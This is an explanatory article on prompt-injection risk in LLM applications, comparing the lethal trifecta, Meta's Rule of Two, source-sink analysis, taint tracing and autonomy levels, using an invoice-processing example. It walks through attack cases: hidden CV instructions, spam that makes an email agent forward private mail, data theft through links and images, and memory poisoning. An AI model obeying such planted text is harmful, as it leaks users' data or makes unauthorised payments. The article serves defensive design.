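# How Autonomy and Write Access Shape the Prompt Injection Risk of LLM Applications

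## What is prompt injection, and what kinds of application does it threaten?

Prompt injection is a security weakness of software built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It occurs when a model treats text that the developer meant as data as an instruction and follows it. For example, a program that summarises web pages gives the model each page along with an instruction to summarise it. If someone has put their own instruction in the page, the model may follow that one instead. The attacker only needs a way to get text into the model's input, not a password or a bug in the surrounding code. How much the attacker gains depends on the application. They gain little by making a translation service print a wrong sentence, but they might get an email assistant to forward a user's mailbox.

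### One sequence of tokens

An LLM takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. Everything the model is meant to take into account has to be in that sequence. A typical call contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the application has fetched, such as a web page or an email. The application sends these parts as separate messages and gives each one a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, lists five roles: system (OpenAI's own messages), developer, user, assistant (the model's earlier output) and tool (the output of other programs). Software then converts the whole conversation into tokens, with special markers where each role begins and ends.

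A message's role is supposed to determine its authority. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Tool output and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranking message has delegated authority to that text. The model learns this ranking in training and can learn it incompletely. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification.

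An operating system can keep data from being run as instructions by marking a region of memory as non-executable, which stops the processor from running anything stored there. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that current language models lack an equivalent. The first layer of a model converts each token into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. The word "delete" gets the same vector whether it came from the developer or from a stranger's email, so the later layers have to infer its source from context.

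They do this poorly, at least in the models that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate from a model's internal activations which role it was assigning to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in each of the five role labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' words as tool output. If the models had relied on the labels, the probability that the probes gave to "user" would have dropped to around zero. Instead, text that sounded like a user still registered as a user, with a probability between 76% and 88% across four models, and the probability of "tool" never passed 20%.

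Attacks succeeded more often when the same confusion was stronger. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file and measured how strongly the injected command registered as user text. The success rate rose from 2% in the group where it registered most weakly to 70% in the group where it registered most strongly. They probed models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work, so these percentages may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

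Zverev and colleagues tried to repair this by building the missing marker into the model. If a token's embedding is *e*, their method keeps *e* when the token is part of an instruction and replaces it with *Re* when the token is data, where *R* is a fixed rotation. In practice, *R* turns each successive pair of coordinates by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The model can then tell instruction tokens and data tokens apart from the first layer onward. After ordinary instruction training without attack examples, the modified models resisted injection better than versions that relied on written delimiters. The average attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the injection worked, fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

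This is a real improvement, but it falls well short of reliably blocking attacks. The tests covered single exchanges with six fairly small models, of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The method also requires the application to identify in advance which text is data. An email program can do this, but a general assistant often can't, because people paste instructions and documents into it together.

### Origin of the term

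The software developer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (September 2022). He was responding to examples by Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence that contained an order. The model carried out the order. Warning it beforehand that the text might contain tricks did not prevent this.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that are queried in the language SQL. A careless program inserts whatever a visitor typed directly into a database command, so if the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database executes it. Willison saw that developers were assembling prompts in the same way, by joining their own text to a stranger's. The standard defence against SQL injection is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's input separately and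 the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped that LLM providers might offer something similar, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture of the time.

The analogy with SQL injection can mislead, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database engine handles commands and values separately, so a parameterised query can enforce the boundary between them. Inside an LLM, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". He therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that can be persuaded to use its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The rotated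 embeddings of Zverev and colleagues are perhaps the nearest thing yet to Willison's parameterised prompt, but some attacks still get through them, which supports David C's view.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the user supplies the hostile text. An early case came within days of Willison's post, when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. People soon wrote posts that made the bot recite its instructions or publish a threat. The attackers were the bot's users, and they mainly harmed the startup's reputation.

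In indirect injection, a third party plants the injected text in something that the application reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Greshake and colleagues observed that earlier discussion had assumed the attacker was the person typing to the model. That assumption fails once an application retrieves outside material, because an attacker can then reach other people's sessions without direct access to the system. They showed this against Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Text on the page that was invisible to the user could change the chatbot's behaviour.

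An attacker can plant text on a website or in a code repository, where a search may later retrieve it, or email it straight to the target. David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter has done nothing unusual and may never see the line.

The boundary between direct and indirect injection is not always clear. Greshake and colleagues also describe attackers who trick users into copying a hostile passage and pasting it into a chatbot. The user supplies the text, as in direct injection, but is the victim, as in indirect injection. NVIDIA's security guidance, *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, classifies injections by whether the adversary and the user are the same person, which makes this attack indirect. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*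 (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term for both forms. The distinction is still useful for comparing applications because it identifies whether the designer has to distrust the user or whoever wrote the content the application reads.

Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse them. Willison (2024) distinguishes them by their targets. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, typically to get it to produce content it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection attacks an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, and there is no injection unless the application combines them. Usage also varies here, since NVIDIA counts a well-known family of jailbreak prompts as direct injection.

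A practical argument supports Willison's narrower sense of the term. A model that refused every jailbreak could still forward the wrong email to the wrong person, because forwarding an email doesn't look objectionable in itself. Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who equate prompt injection with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as chatbots embarrassing their makers, and so as somebody else's concern.

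### Tools and five kinds of application

A tool is a function that the application lets the model call, such as a search, a database query or sending an email. In the setup OpenAI describes, a system or developer message lists the available tools and explains how to address each one. The model calls a tool by generating a message with the tool's name as recipient. The tool runs, its response is added to the conversation as a new message, and the application invokes the model again. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn. The loop matters for security because every tool result adds new text to the conversation, and every tool call triggers an action in another system. Some of those actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to undo.

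Applications differ in how much of this cycle they leave to the model. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code determines the steps, from agents, in which the model does. Applications can be divided more finely into five kinds.

A fixed pipeline runs its model calls and tools in an order that code sets in advance. In one of Anthropic's examples, the first call writes marketing copy and the second translates it. The code may check the copy between the two calls and stop if something is wrong, but the model does not influence which step comes next.

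A retrieval system fetches documents relevant to a question and has the model answer from them. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the usual design, in which the system converts the question into a vector, finds stored passages with similar vectors, and adds their text to the model's input. The order of steps can be as fixed as a pipeline's, but the retrieved text changes with the question and the contents of the collection.

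In a research loop, the model searches, reads the results, and uses them to choose the next search. Anthropic describes a version for complex search tasks in which one model call evaluates, after each round, whether further searches are worthwhile. Nobody knows at the start how many rounds the loop will run or which pages it will retrieve.

A planning agent plans its own steps towards a goal, chooses tools and may revise the plan. Dehghantanha summarises its operation as a cycle of planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the agent's state, which repeats until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Developers commonly limit the number of iterations. Coding assistants often work this way because the files that need changing only become clear during the task.

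A write-capable agent has tools that can change something outside the conversation. It might edit files, run code, send messages or spend money. Examples include a customer-service agent that can issue refunds and a coding assistant that can save its changes.

These categories overlap. "Write-capable" describes a permission, while the other four describe how an application decides its next step, so a developer can add write access to any of them. A fixed pipeline has write access if its last step sends an email, while a planning agent that can only read files does not. Products also combine categories, such as a planning agent that uses a retrieval system as one of its tools.

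### The invoice task

Handling invoices that suppliers send by email is a common job that a developer could give to any of the five. Someone at the receiving company opens the attached invoice and finds the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account to pay. They compare these with the purchase order and the supplier details the company has on file, and write back if something does not match. If everything agrees, they enter the invoice in the accounts and arrange the payment. Invoices come in many layouts, so reading them is tedious to automate with conventional code and a natural use for an LLM.

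Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar agent, which searches a set of files for the month's invoices and emails the information to the accounting department. They warn that in a naive version, a single file could contain instructions that make the agent read other files and send their contents to an attacker. When the invoices arrive by email, outsiders supply input from the first step, because the task requires receiving documents from other companies.

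Five features account for most of the difference between one invoice-handling program and another. Autonomy is the extent to which the model, rather than fixed code, decides which step comes next and when to stop. Exposure to outside data is the share of the program's input that someone other than the developer or a trusted user could have written or altered, including a supplier's attachment and the text of the covering email. Access to private data covers what the program can look up, from the one matching purchase order to the company's entire correspondence. Write access ranges from saving a draft entry to releasing a payment. The fifth feature is the type of user, since an accounts clerk normally wants the right supplier to get the right sum, but a member of the public using an open supplier portal may not. A developer can set each of these more or less separately, so a program that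 plans its own steps may be unable to make payments, while a rigid pipeline may pay every invoice that passes its checks.

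## What must be true of an application for an injected instruction to do harm?

According to NVIDIA, an attacker who wants to exploit an LLM application needs a way to get text into it and a downstream effect that the text can trigger. Any program that reads suppliers' emails gives outsiders a way in. The effect depends on what the program can do after the model reads an email. If it only shows a clerk a summary, a planted instruction can distort the summary. If it can also search files, send mail or release payments, the attacker may be able to choose which action it takes and control the details.

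For this reason, NVIDIA attributes most of the risk to the tools. When no tool can take a sensitive action, the company considers misinformation the main danger, however complex the workflow. Misinformation can still cause financial loss if a planted line makes the summary show the wrong bank account and the clerk copies that number into the payment system. The attacker then gets the money, although the program itself could not pay anyone.

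Almost every useful application meets both conditions to some degree, since most read outside text and do something with the result. The conditions help a designer see where to look for risk, but they exclude very few designs. Two more selective rules, both from 2025, specify combinations of abilities to avoid.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal data. When an application has all three, planted text can direct the model to fetch the data and send it out. If any one is missing, this theft fails because the attacker has no data to take, no way to instruct the model, or no way to receive the data.

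His example is a single product with all three properties, a set of tools from the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub offered the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. They let an agent read private repositories and public issues, which are reports that anyone can file. The agent could then propose code changes in a way that exposed what it had read.

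Tools that look harmless separately can form the trifecta when combined. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case, first reported by Snyk Labs, in which an agent used two MCP servers (programs that supply tools), one to fetch web pages and one to convert files to plain text. A user asked for a summary of a page, and hidden instructions on the page led the agent to read local data and send it to the attacker. Each tool call was valid in isolation, and the harm was visible only in the whole sequence. A designer therefore has to check for all three properties across the entire application, and check again whenever somebody connects another tool. Willison points out that vendors cannot do this for users who mix tools from different sources.

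By June 2025 Willison could list 17 products, among them ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which people had reported data theft of this kind. Almost all the vendors had fixed the problem promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. Willison explains in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a running collection on his weblog, that external communication is by far the easiest property to restrict without making the system much less useful. OpenAI took the same approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting released in June 2026 that limits outbound network requests. Injected text can still reach the model and spoil an answer, but there are fewer ways for data to reach the attacker.

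Ways for data to leave an application are easy to miss, because loading an image or opening a link also sends a request to someone's server. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could email the user's own inbox without approval. Such messages look like internal communication, but Willison reported in May 2026 that they could contain images from external sites. When the user opened one in a mail reader, after the agent had finished, the request for the image could carry data to an attacker.

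### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, builds on the trifecta and on an older browser security rule, Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*. Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, and its rule allows code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, high privilege, and an unsafe programming language, such as C++, in which mistakes can corrupt memory. Meta's version allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session, until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously, but under supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check.

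| | Lethal trifecta (Willison) | Rule of Two (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | Can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Access to private data | Can access sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | Can communicate externally in a way that could steal data | Can change state or communicate externally |
| Harm in view | Data theft | Data theft and unwanted changes |

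The practical difference is that Meta's properties also cover changes of state, such as overwriting a file or moving money. A program that reads suppliers' emails and can release payments, but can't look up private records or send messages, lacks the trifecta. It still has all three of Meta's properties, because the payment system is sensitive and a payment changes its state. Willison (2025) welcomed the addition in *New prompt injection papers*, writing that the trifecta's one problem was that it covered only exfiltration, when injection could have even nastier results.

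Security engineers classify these harms as breaches of confidentiality or integrity. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a framework for testing tool servers, checks for each separately. A run breaches confidentiality if protected content appears somewhere the attacker controls, such as the receiving end of a message. It breaches integrity if the agent takes an unauthorised high-impact action, even if no secret leaves the system.

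### How the Email-Bot attack works and fails

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises new mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email containing an instruction to collect private messages and forward them. Email-Bot reads the spam while preparing a summary and follows the instruction by searching the inbox and emailing the results to the attacker. Each stage depends on a different property. Email-Bot receives the instruction because it processes untrusted input, finds the messages because it has private access, and sends them because it can communicate externally.

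The developer can remove the untrusted input by letting Email-Bot process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The spam then never enters the model's context. This protection depends on judging senders correctly, since a friend may forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account.

The developer can instead remove access to private data, for example by running Email-Bot in a test environment with no real mail. The model may still follow the instructions in the spam, but it has no private mail to leak. The drawback is that an inbox assistant is of little use if it can't read the user's mail.

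The remaining option is to restrict communication. Email-Bot may then write only to trusted recipients, or a person must check each draft before it goes out. The injection can still succeed, and the model may follow the spam and even gather the private messages, but the theft fails because the attack is stopped before delivery. This works only if the restriction is enforced outside the model. Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because its limits are deterministic and do not depend on an AI system that an attacker could also subvert.

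Often the task itself settles which property has to stay. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an agent that reviews code from an unknown contributor. Untrusted content is the whole job there, so the developer has to keep secrets out of reach or turn off network access. The same goes for handling invoices, where the developer can limit what the program looks up, or stop it from paying and writing to anyone without a check. (Meta's own sketches of a travel assistant, a web researcher and an internal coding agent each restrict a different property.)

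### Sessions and one-way switches

Meta counts properties per session because injected text acts through the context window, the text the model reads when it generates a response. A new session starts with a fresh window, so an instruction the agent read in an earlier session can't direct what it does with the new session's data. A developer can therefore give different abilities to different sessions.

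An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another within a session, if the switch is in a safe direction. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access and no private data, then loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens the company's internal systems. Its context may already contain a planted instruction by then, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

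The switch has to be one-way because the context keeps what the agent has read. If communication came back on after the agent had opened the internal systems, the context could hold both the attacker's instruction and the private data, and the agent could send that data out. Meta mentions only communication here, but its third property also covers changes of state, so the agent would have to lose write access at the same time. For example, an invoice program could consult a supplier's public website, disconnect, then open the purchase order and leave a draft for the clerk. Meta doesn't list the other safe transitions, but its general test for them is that the attacker must not be able to get from untrusted input, through sensitive access, to an outside effect.

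A new context window can still carry risk from an earlier session, because many agents save notes to memory in one session and load them in another. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a test case where an attacker gets an agent to save a confidential financial forecast to memory. Three days later, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the saved note while drafting it. Someone who checked each session separately for the properties that make harm possible could miss the connection.

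Injected instructions can persist in an agent's memory as well as in data, and their effect can fade or first appear in later sessions. *MemHarmBench* (2026) exposed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to a planted rule once, then gave it the same later task after zero, two or four unrelated sessions. With each of the two models tested, there were nine cases in which the agent followed the rule at once but not after four sessions. In three cases, the agent ignored the rule at first but followed it after four sessions. For an agent with memory, the per-session count therefore holds only if the designer treats notes from contaminated sessions as untrusted input.

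### Is untrusted input plus write access safe?

Meta's post included a diagram of three overlapping circles. The centre, where all three properties meet, was labelled "danger", and the overlaps between pairs were labelled "safe". Willison praised the framework in his post of 2 November 2025 but disagreed that every pair is safe. He argued that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state can cause harm even without access to private data. He also recognised that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

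Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the access property covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without that property can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that do not matter to its user's security. He gave the example of an agent in a tight sandbox, an environment cut off from everything else. Willison recorded in a second update that Meta had also changed "safe" to "lower risk" in the diagram.

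Ayzenberg's definition answers much of the objection, but it makes the rule stricter than its name suggests. If every system worth attacking counts as sensitive, then write access to such a system gives an agent two of the three properties, and reading untrusted input gives it the third. The rule therefore requires supervision for any agent that both reads outside text and can make changes that matter.

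Applied to agents, Chromium's rule for browser code also allows only one of untrustworthy input and high privilege. A language model that can't reliably separate instructions from data resembles the unsafe programming language in that rule. Browser engineers can often remove the risk by rewriting the code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, but agent developers have no equivalent replacement for the model, so the unsafe component is always present.

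Ayzenberg's wording also leaves out harm to other people, because it covers only systems that are important to the agent's user. An agent with an empty sandbox and an open internet connection could still send spam to strangers. Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats its rule does not address.

The same list includes agents' own mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges and less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. Meta adds that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to established principles such as least privilege, which gives each component only the access it needs. It also expects the rule to fit some popular uses poorly, such as background tasks that a person can't conveniently supervise.

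In September 2026, Meta launched a product of this difficult kind, a personal agent called Muse. It stores users' data and the credentials for services they connect, and it can go online and send invitations on their behalf. Meta (2026) says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without approval from a separate agent called Sentinel. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Muse thus relies on the rule's exception for supervised agents. A year earlier, Meta had described oversight agents as a subject for further research.

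In November, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that researchers had found a chain of flaws in Muse that a single malicious web page could exploit to reach a user's private chats. Counting an application's properties does not protect against flaws in the software that is supposed to enforce the limits.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses source-sink analysis, an established method in software security. Under this analysis, an attack needs both a source, which is a way for the attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool.

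Source-sink analysis is close to NVIDIA's pair of conditions, but it examines individual paths through an application. The Rule of Two classifies a whole session, whereas a developer using source-sink analysis on the invoice program would check separately whether text in an attachment can affect the choice of payee, the recipient of an email or the terms of a file search. The developer can then protect the path to the payee and leave a harmless one alone. UT Austin's slides rank sinks by whether the user can undo the result. For example, a user can restore an altered file from a saved copy of the project but can't make a disclosed key secret again.

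OpenAI emphasises sinks because sources have become harder to screen. In its experience, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. A hostile email may look like routine correspondence about a company reorganisation. Filtering it out is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so a separate system flags suspicious messages and caps refunds to limit the loss when a deception works.

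OpenAI applies this to web links, since a web address can itself carry private data to whoever runs the site. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already seen that exact address in public. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain their secrets. Otherwise, the agent has to find a different site or the user gets a warning. A list of trusted sites would protect less well, because a trusted site may redirect the request to another one. OpenAI claims only that the check stops the agent from quietly leaking data through the address. The page may still contain harmful instructions.

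Small exceptions can defeat a control of this kind. Anthropic had limited Claude's page-fetching tool to addresses the user had entered or its search tool had returned. In July 2026 Willison described Ayush Paul's discovery that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. A hostile site used those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

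### Classes without probabilities

The trifecta, the Rule of Two and source-sink analysis identify what an attack could achieve, but not how likely it is to happen. Meta's claim that following its rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically" is about the size of the harm, not its frequency.

The expected loss per task is *p* × *q* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that a task brings hostile text into the application, *q* is the probability that the model then follows that text and completes the harmful action, and *L* is the resulting loss. Removing a property from the application rules out certain large losses, but it doesn't show how large *p* or *q* is for the attacks that remain possible.

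The classes are coarse even for *L*. A program that can open one purchase order and a program that can search a company's entire correspondence both have access to private data, so either rule puts them in the same class, although an attacker would gain far more from the second.

The value of *q* also varies widely within a class. For example, ChatGPT and Claude Code can both combine private data, untrusted content and external communication. OpenAI describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. It worked in 50% of attempts when the user asked for detailed research on the day's emails. According to an Anthropic evaluation that Willison discusses, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against Claude Code across 72 scenarios in July 2026, and none succeeded. Claude Code was running in auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may proceed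 without asking the user.

These figures do not show that one product is safer by the same margin, because the 50% comes from a single attack that researchers had already found to work, while the zero comes from a prepared set of scenarios. If *n* independent trials produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is 0.4% for 720 trials, but about 4% if attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so that only the 72 scenarios count as independent. An attacker who invents a new scenario may succeed more often than that.

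Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. An attacker who tries 100 times against a defence that stops 99% of attempts would then have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison therefore calls 99% a failing grade in application security, and prefers to remove one of the three properties.

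## Does more autonomy by itself mean more risk?

Neither the lethal trifecta nor the Rule of Two includes autonomy as a property. Both frameworks give a fixed pipeline and a planning agent the same result if they read the same emails, search the same files and can use the same payment tool. Other classifications rank AI applications mainly by how much the model decides for itself, which suggests that more autonomy means more risk. NVIDIA also ranks applications this way, but it does not treat a higher level as a higher risk.

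### NVIDIA's four levels

NVIDIA's scale describes how model calls and tools follow one another after a user makes a request.

| Level | Definition | Nearest kind of application |
|---|---|---|
| 0, inference API | One request leads to one call to one model | A pipeline reduced to a single step |
| 1, deterministic system | One request leads to several model calls, in an order that depends on neither the user's input nor the models' results | Fixed pipeline; simple retrieval system |
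| 2, weakly autonomous system | A model can decide whether or how to call a tool or make a further model call, but only at decision points set in advance | Retrieval system that chooses whether or where to search |
| 3, fully autonomous system | The model freely decides if, when and how to call tools or other models, can revise its plan, and decides when to return control to the user | Research loop; planning agent |

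Some systems don't fit the levels exactly. A pipeline whose code checks the model's draft and stops if it finds a fault isn't strictly Level 1, because the result of one call affects whether the next one runs. Retrieval systems can be Level 1 or Level 2. One that always searches once and then answers is Level 1, while NVIDIA lists its own blueprint for enterprise retrieval at Level 2.

A research loop normally belongs at Level 3 because the model decides when to stop. If code fixes the number of rounds at three, the loop is closer to Level 2, because it is effectively a chain of three searches in which the model only chooses what to search for. Planning agents fit Level 3 best, although one that can't revise its plan after starting doesn't fully meet the definition.

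NVIDIA's levels describe the order of steps, not what those steps can change, so write-capable agents have no row of their own. The levels don't measure the model's ability either, since the same model can run at any of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes a different scale based on the user's role, treats autonomy as something a developer can set independently of capability.

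### Counting the paths

A path is one possible sequence of model calls and tools during a run. The examples here are hypothetical. A fixed chain has 1 path. A workflow with three two-way choices has at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and fewer if one of the choices comes up only on some branches. An agent that takes ten steps and freely picks one of five tools at each has 5^10, or about 9.8 million. If it can also stop after any earlier step, the total is about 12.2 million.

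Level 2 workflows contain no loops, so a developer can list every path even without knowing which one a given run will take. At Level 3 the model can return to an earlier point and choose again, and each extra step in the example multiplies the number of possible paths by five. NVIDIA notes that this number is in theory infinite if nothing limits the steps.

The paths that matter for security are those where outside text comes before a dangerous action. Suppose one of the five tools reads incoming email and another releases payments. In 4^10 + 10 × 4^9 = 3,670,016 of the possible ten-step sequences, the agent never makes a payment after reading an email. In the remaining 6.1 million or so, it does. The agent won't take all of these paths equally often, but there are too many for anyone to inspect individually.

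An application with few possible paths can still be dangerous, because the number of paths reflects only the order of tool calls, not what the model writes into them. For example, if a fixed pipeline with a single path copies a bank account number from a supplier's attachment and pays that account, a fraudster can steal the payment by putting their own account number in the attachment.

### Taint tracing

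Developers can stop payments that follow an email without inspecting 6.1 million sequences. They can have the application record when it reads an email and block the payment tool from then on. This is a simple form of taint tracing, in which the application marks a run as having received untrusted data and then refuses sensitive tools or asks for fresh authorisation.

Without loops, a developer can do most of the tracing on a diagram before the application runs. They find each place where outside data enters and mark everything downstream of it. In an invoice pipeline, for example, code might look up the supplier's bank account in the company's records before a model reads the attachment and extracts the amount. The diagram shows that the attachment can affect the amount but not the payee. If it could affect both, moving the lookup ahead of the model might fix the problem, and NVIDIA says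 that reordering is often enough at Level 1. At Level 2, the developer traces each path and concentrates on those where untrusted data reaches a sensitive tool.

In a loop, the result of any step can affect every later one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to track this influence. In its basic design, every message in the agent's history is labeled T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and a single U message makes the label of the whole history U. The model's next output inherits the label of everything the model has just read, because there is no precise way to trace which parts of the input shaped it. The application allows a consequential tool call only if the call is labeled T.

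In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to read the top three emails and send them to someone on Slack, which takes two tool calls. Reading the emails changes the history's label to U, and the model's request to send the message inherits that label. The policy then forbids the request, even if none of the emails contains an attack and even though the user asked for the message to be sent. Nothing in the basic design changes U back to T, so if an agent opens a web page at step 2 of a 50-step task, the remaining 48 steps are untrusted.

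Secrecy labels tighten in the same way. Costa and colleagues give each piece of data a list of people who may read it, and anything derived from two sources keeps only the names on both lists. If one document is open to A, B and C and another to B, C and D, text based on both may go only to B and C. Using more documents can shorten the list but never lengthen it.

According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive when labels pass through model calls. Security researchers call this label creep. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that label creep can make agents unusable unless there are safe rules for removing labels.

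An application can trace influence more precisely by running the model with and without a suspect passage and comparing the results, but Kim and colleagues consider this too slow for agents that have to respond quickly. Searching for copied text takes less computation, but *Ghost in the Agent* points out that a model may reword what it read, or that hostile text may influence only the model's choice of tool. The tracker in that paper, NeuroTaint, looks for such influence in the record of a finished run, so it can help explain a fraudulent payment but can't stop it. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint detected flows from untrusted sources to privileged tools substantially better than a tracker modelled on that of Costa and colleagues.

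NVIDIA calls taint tracing at Level 3 "almost intractable" in the general case. That seems right if the goal is to predict where untrusted data will go or to mark only what it has influenced. Marking everything that comes after the untrusted data is easy, as the label arithmetic shows, but the application then blocks or stops to ask about a lot of legitimate work. Some designs reduce the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools.

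### Four combinations of autonomy and tools

NVIDIA says that "increasing autonomy levels do not inherently represent increasing risk". At higher levels, the system's behaviour is harder to predict, so the effect of untrusted data is harder to assess, but most of the danger lies in the tools. NVIDIA advises developers to treat a tool as potentially sensitive if it needs the user's delegated authority or causes a physical change, such as a tool that buys something, sends an email or sets a thermostat.

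Autonomy and tools can therefore vary separately, as four versions of the invoice program illustrate.

| | Harmless tools | Sensitive tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | A pipeline extracts the amount and shows it to a clerk. An injection can falsify the figure. | A pipeline extracts the amount and pays the invoice. The developer can check on a diagram what the attachment affects. |
| **High autonomy** | An agent researches a supplier on public websites and writes a report. An injection can distort the report or prolong the search. | An agent reads mail, searches company files and makes payments as it sees fit. An injection may determine which tools it uses and how. |

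In NVIDIA's view, the payment pipeline may be fairly low-risk if the developer can clearly separate the payment tool from untrusted input. Otherwise, its fixed order of steps offers little protection. The research agent may also be fairly low-risk if someone validates its report before anyone relies on it. NVIDIA calls for further analysis only of complex workflows with sensitive tools.

The research agent does carry one risk that comes from autonomy alone. Costa and colleagues list higher operating costs among attackers' possible goals, since injected text can make an agent take more turns or use expensive tools unnecessarily. A fixed pipeline can't take extra turns. The developer can limit this loss with a budget, and it is small compared with a stolen mailbox.

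A stronger objection is that autonomy makes the same sensitive tools more dangerous. In a fixed pipeline, injected text may change the contents of a planned email, but it can't add a payment that the code never makes at that point. In a planning agent with both tools, it may do either. Kim and colleagues argue that a more flexible workflow makes it more likely that an attacker can redirect what the agent does. Autonomy can also raise *L*, the loss from a successful attack, because the attacker may reach the agent's most damaging tool, not just the one the workflow would call next. This is consistent with NVIDIA's view that the combination is the problem, but it means a developer can't score autonomy and tools separately and add the scores.

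NVIDIA's guidance sometimes blurs the distinction between autonomy level and risk. It describes Levels 1 and 2 as having a "slightly elevated level of risk", and adds that classifying an application by level makes its overall risk simpler to identify. Someone who read only those passages might well mistake the level for a risk score.

Data from real use also suggest that more autonomy does not by itself mean more risk. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude, the company's model, to score 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API. Each call was scored separately for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and the scores were averaged within groups of similar calls. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records for users who asked for them averaged 3.2 for autonomy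 and 4.4 for risk. The region of high autonomy and high risk was "sparsely populated but not empty", and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest cases were tests.

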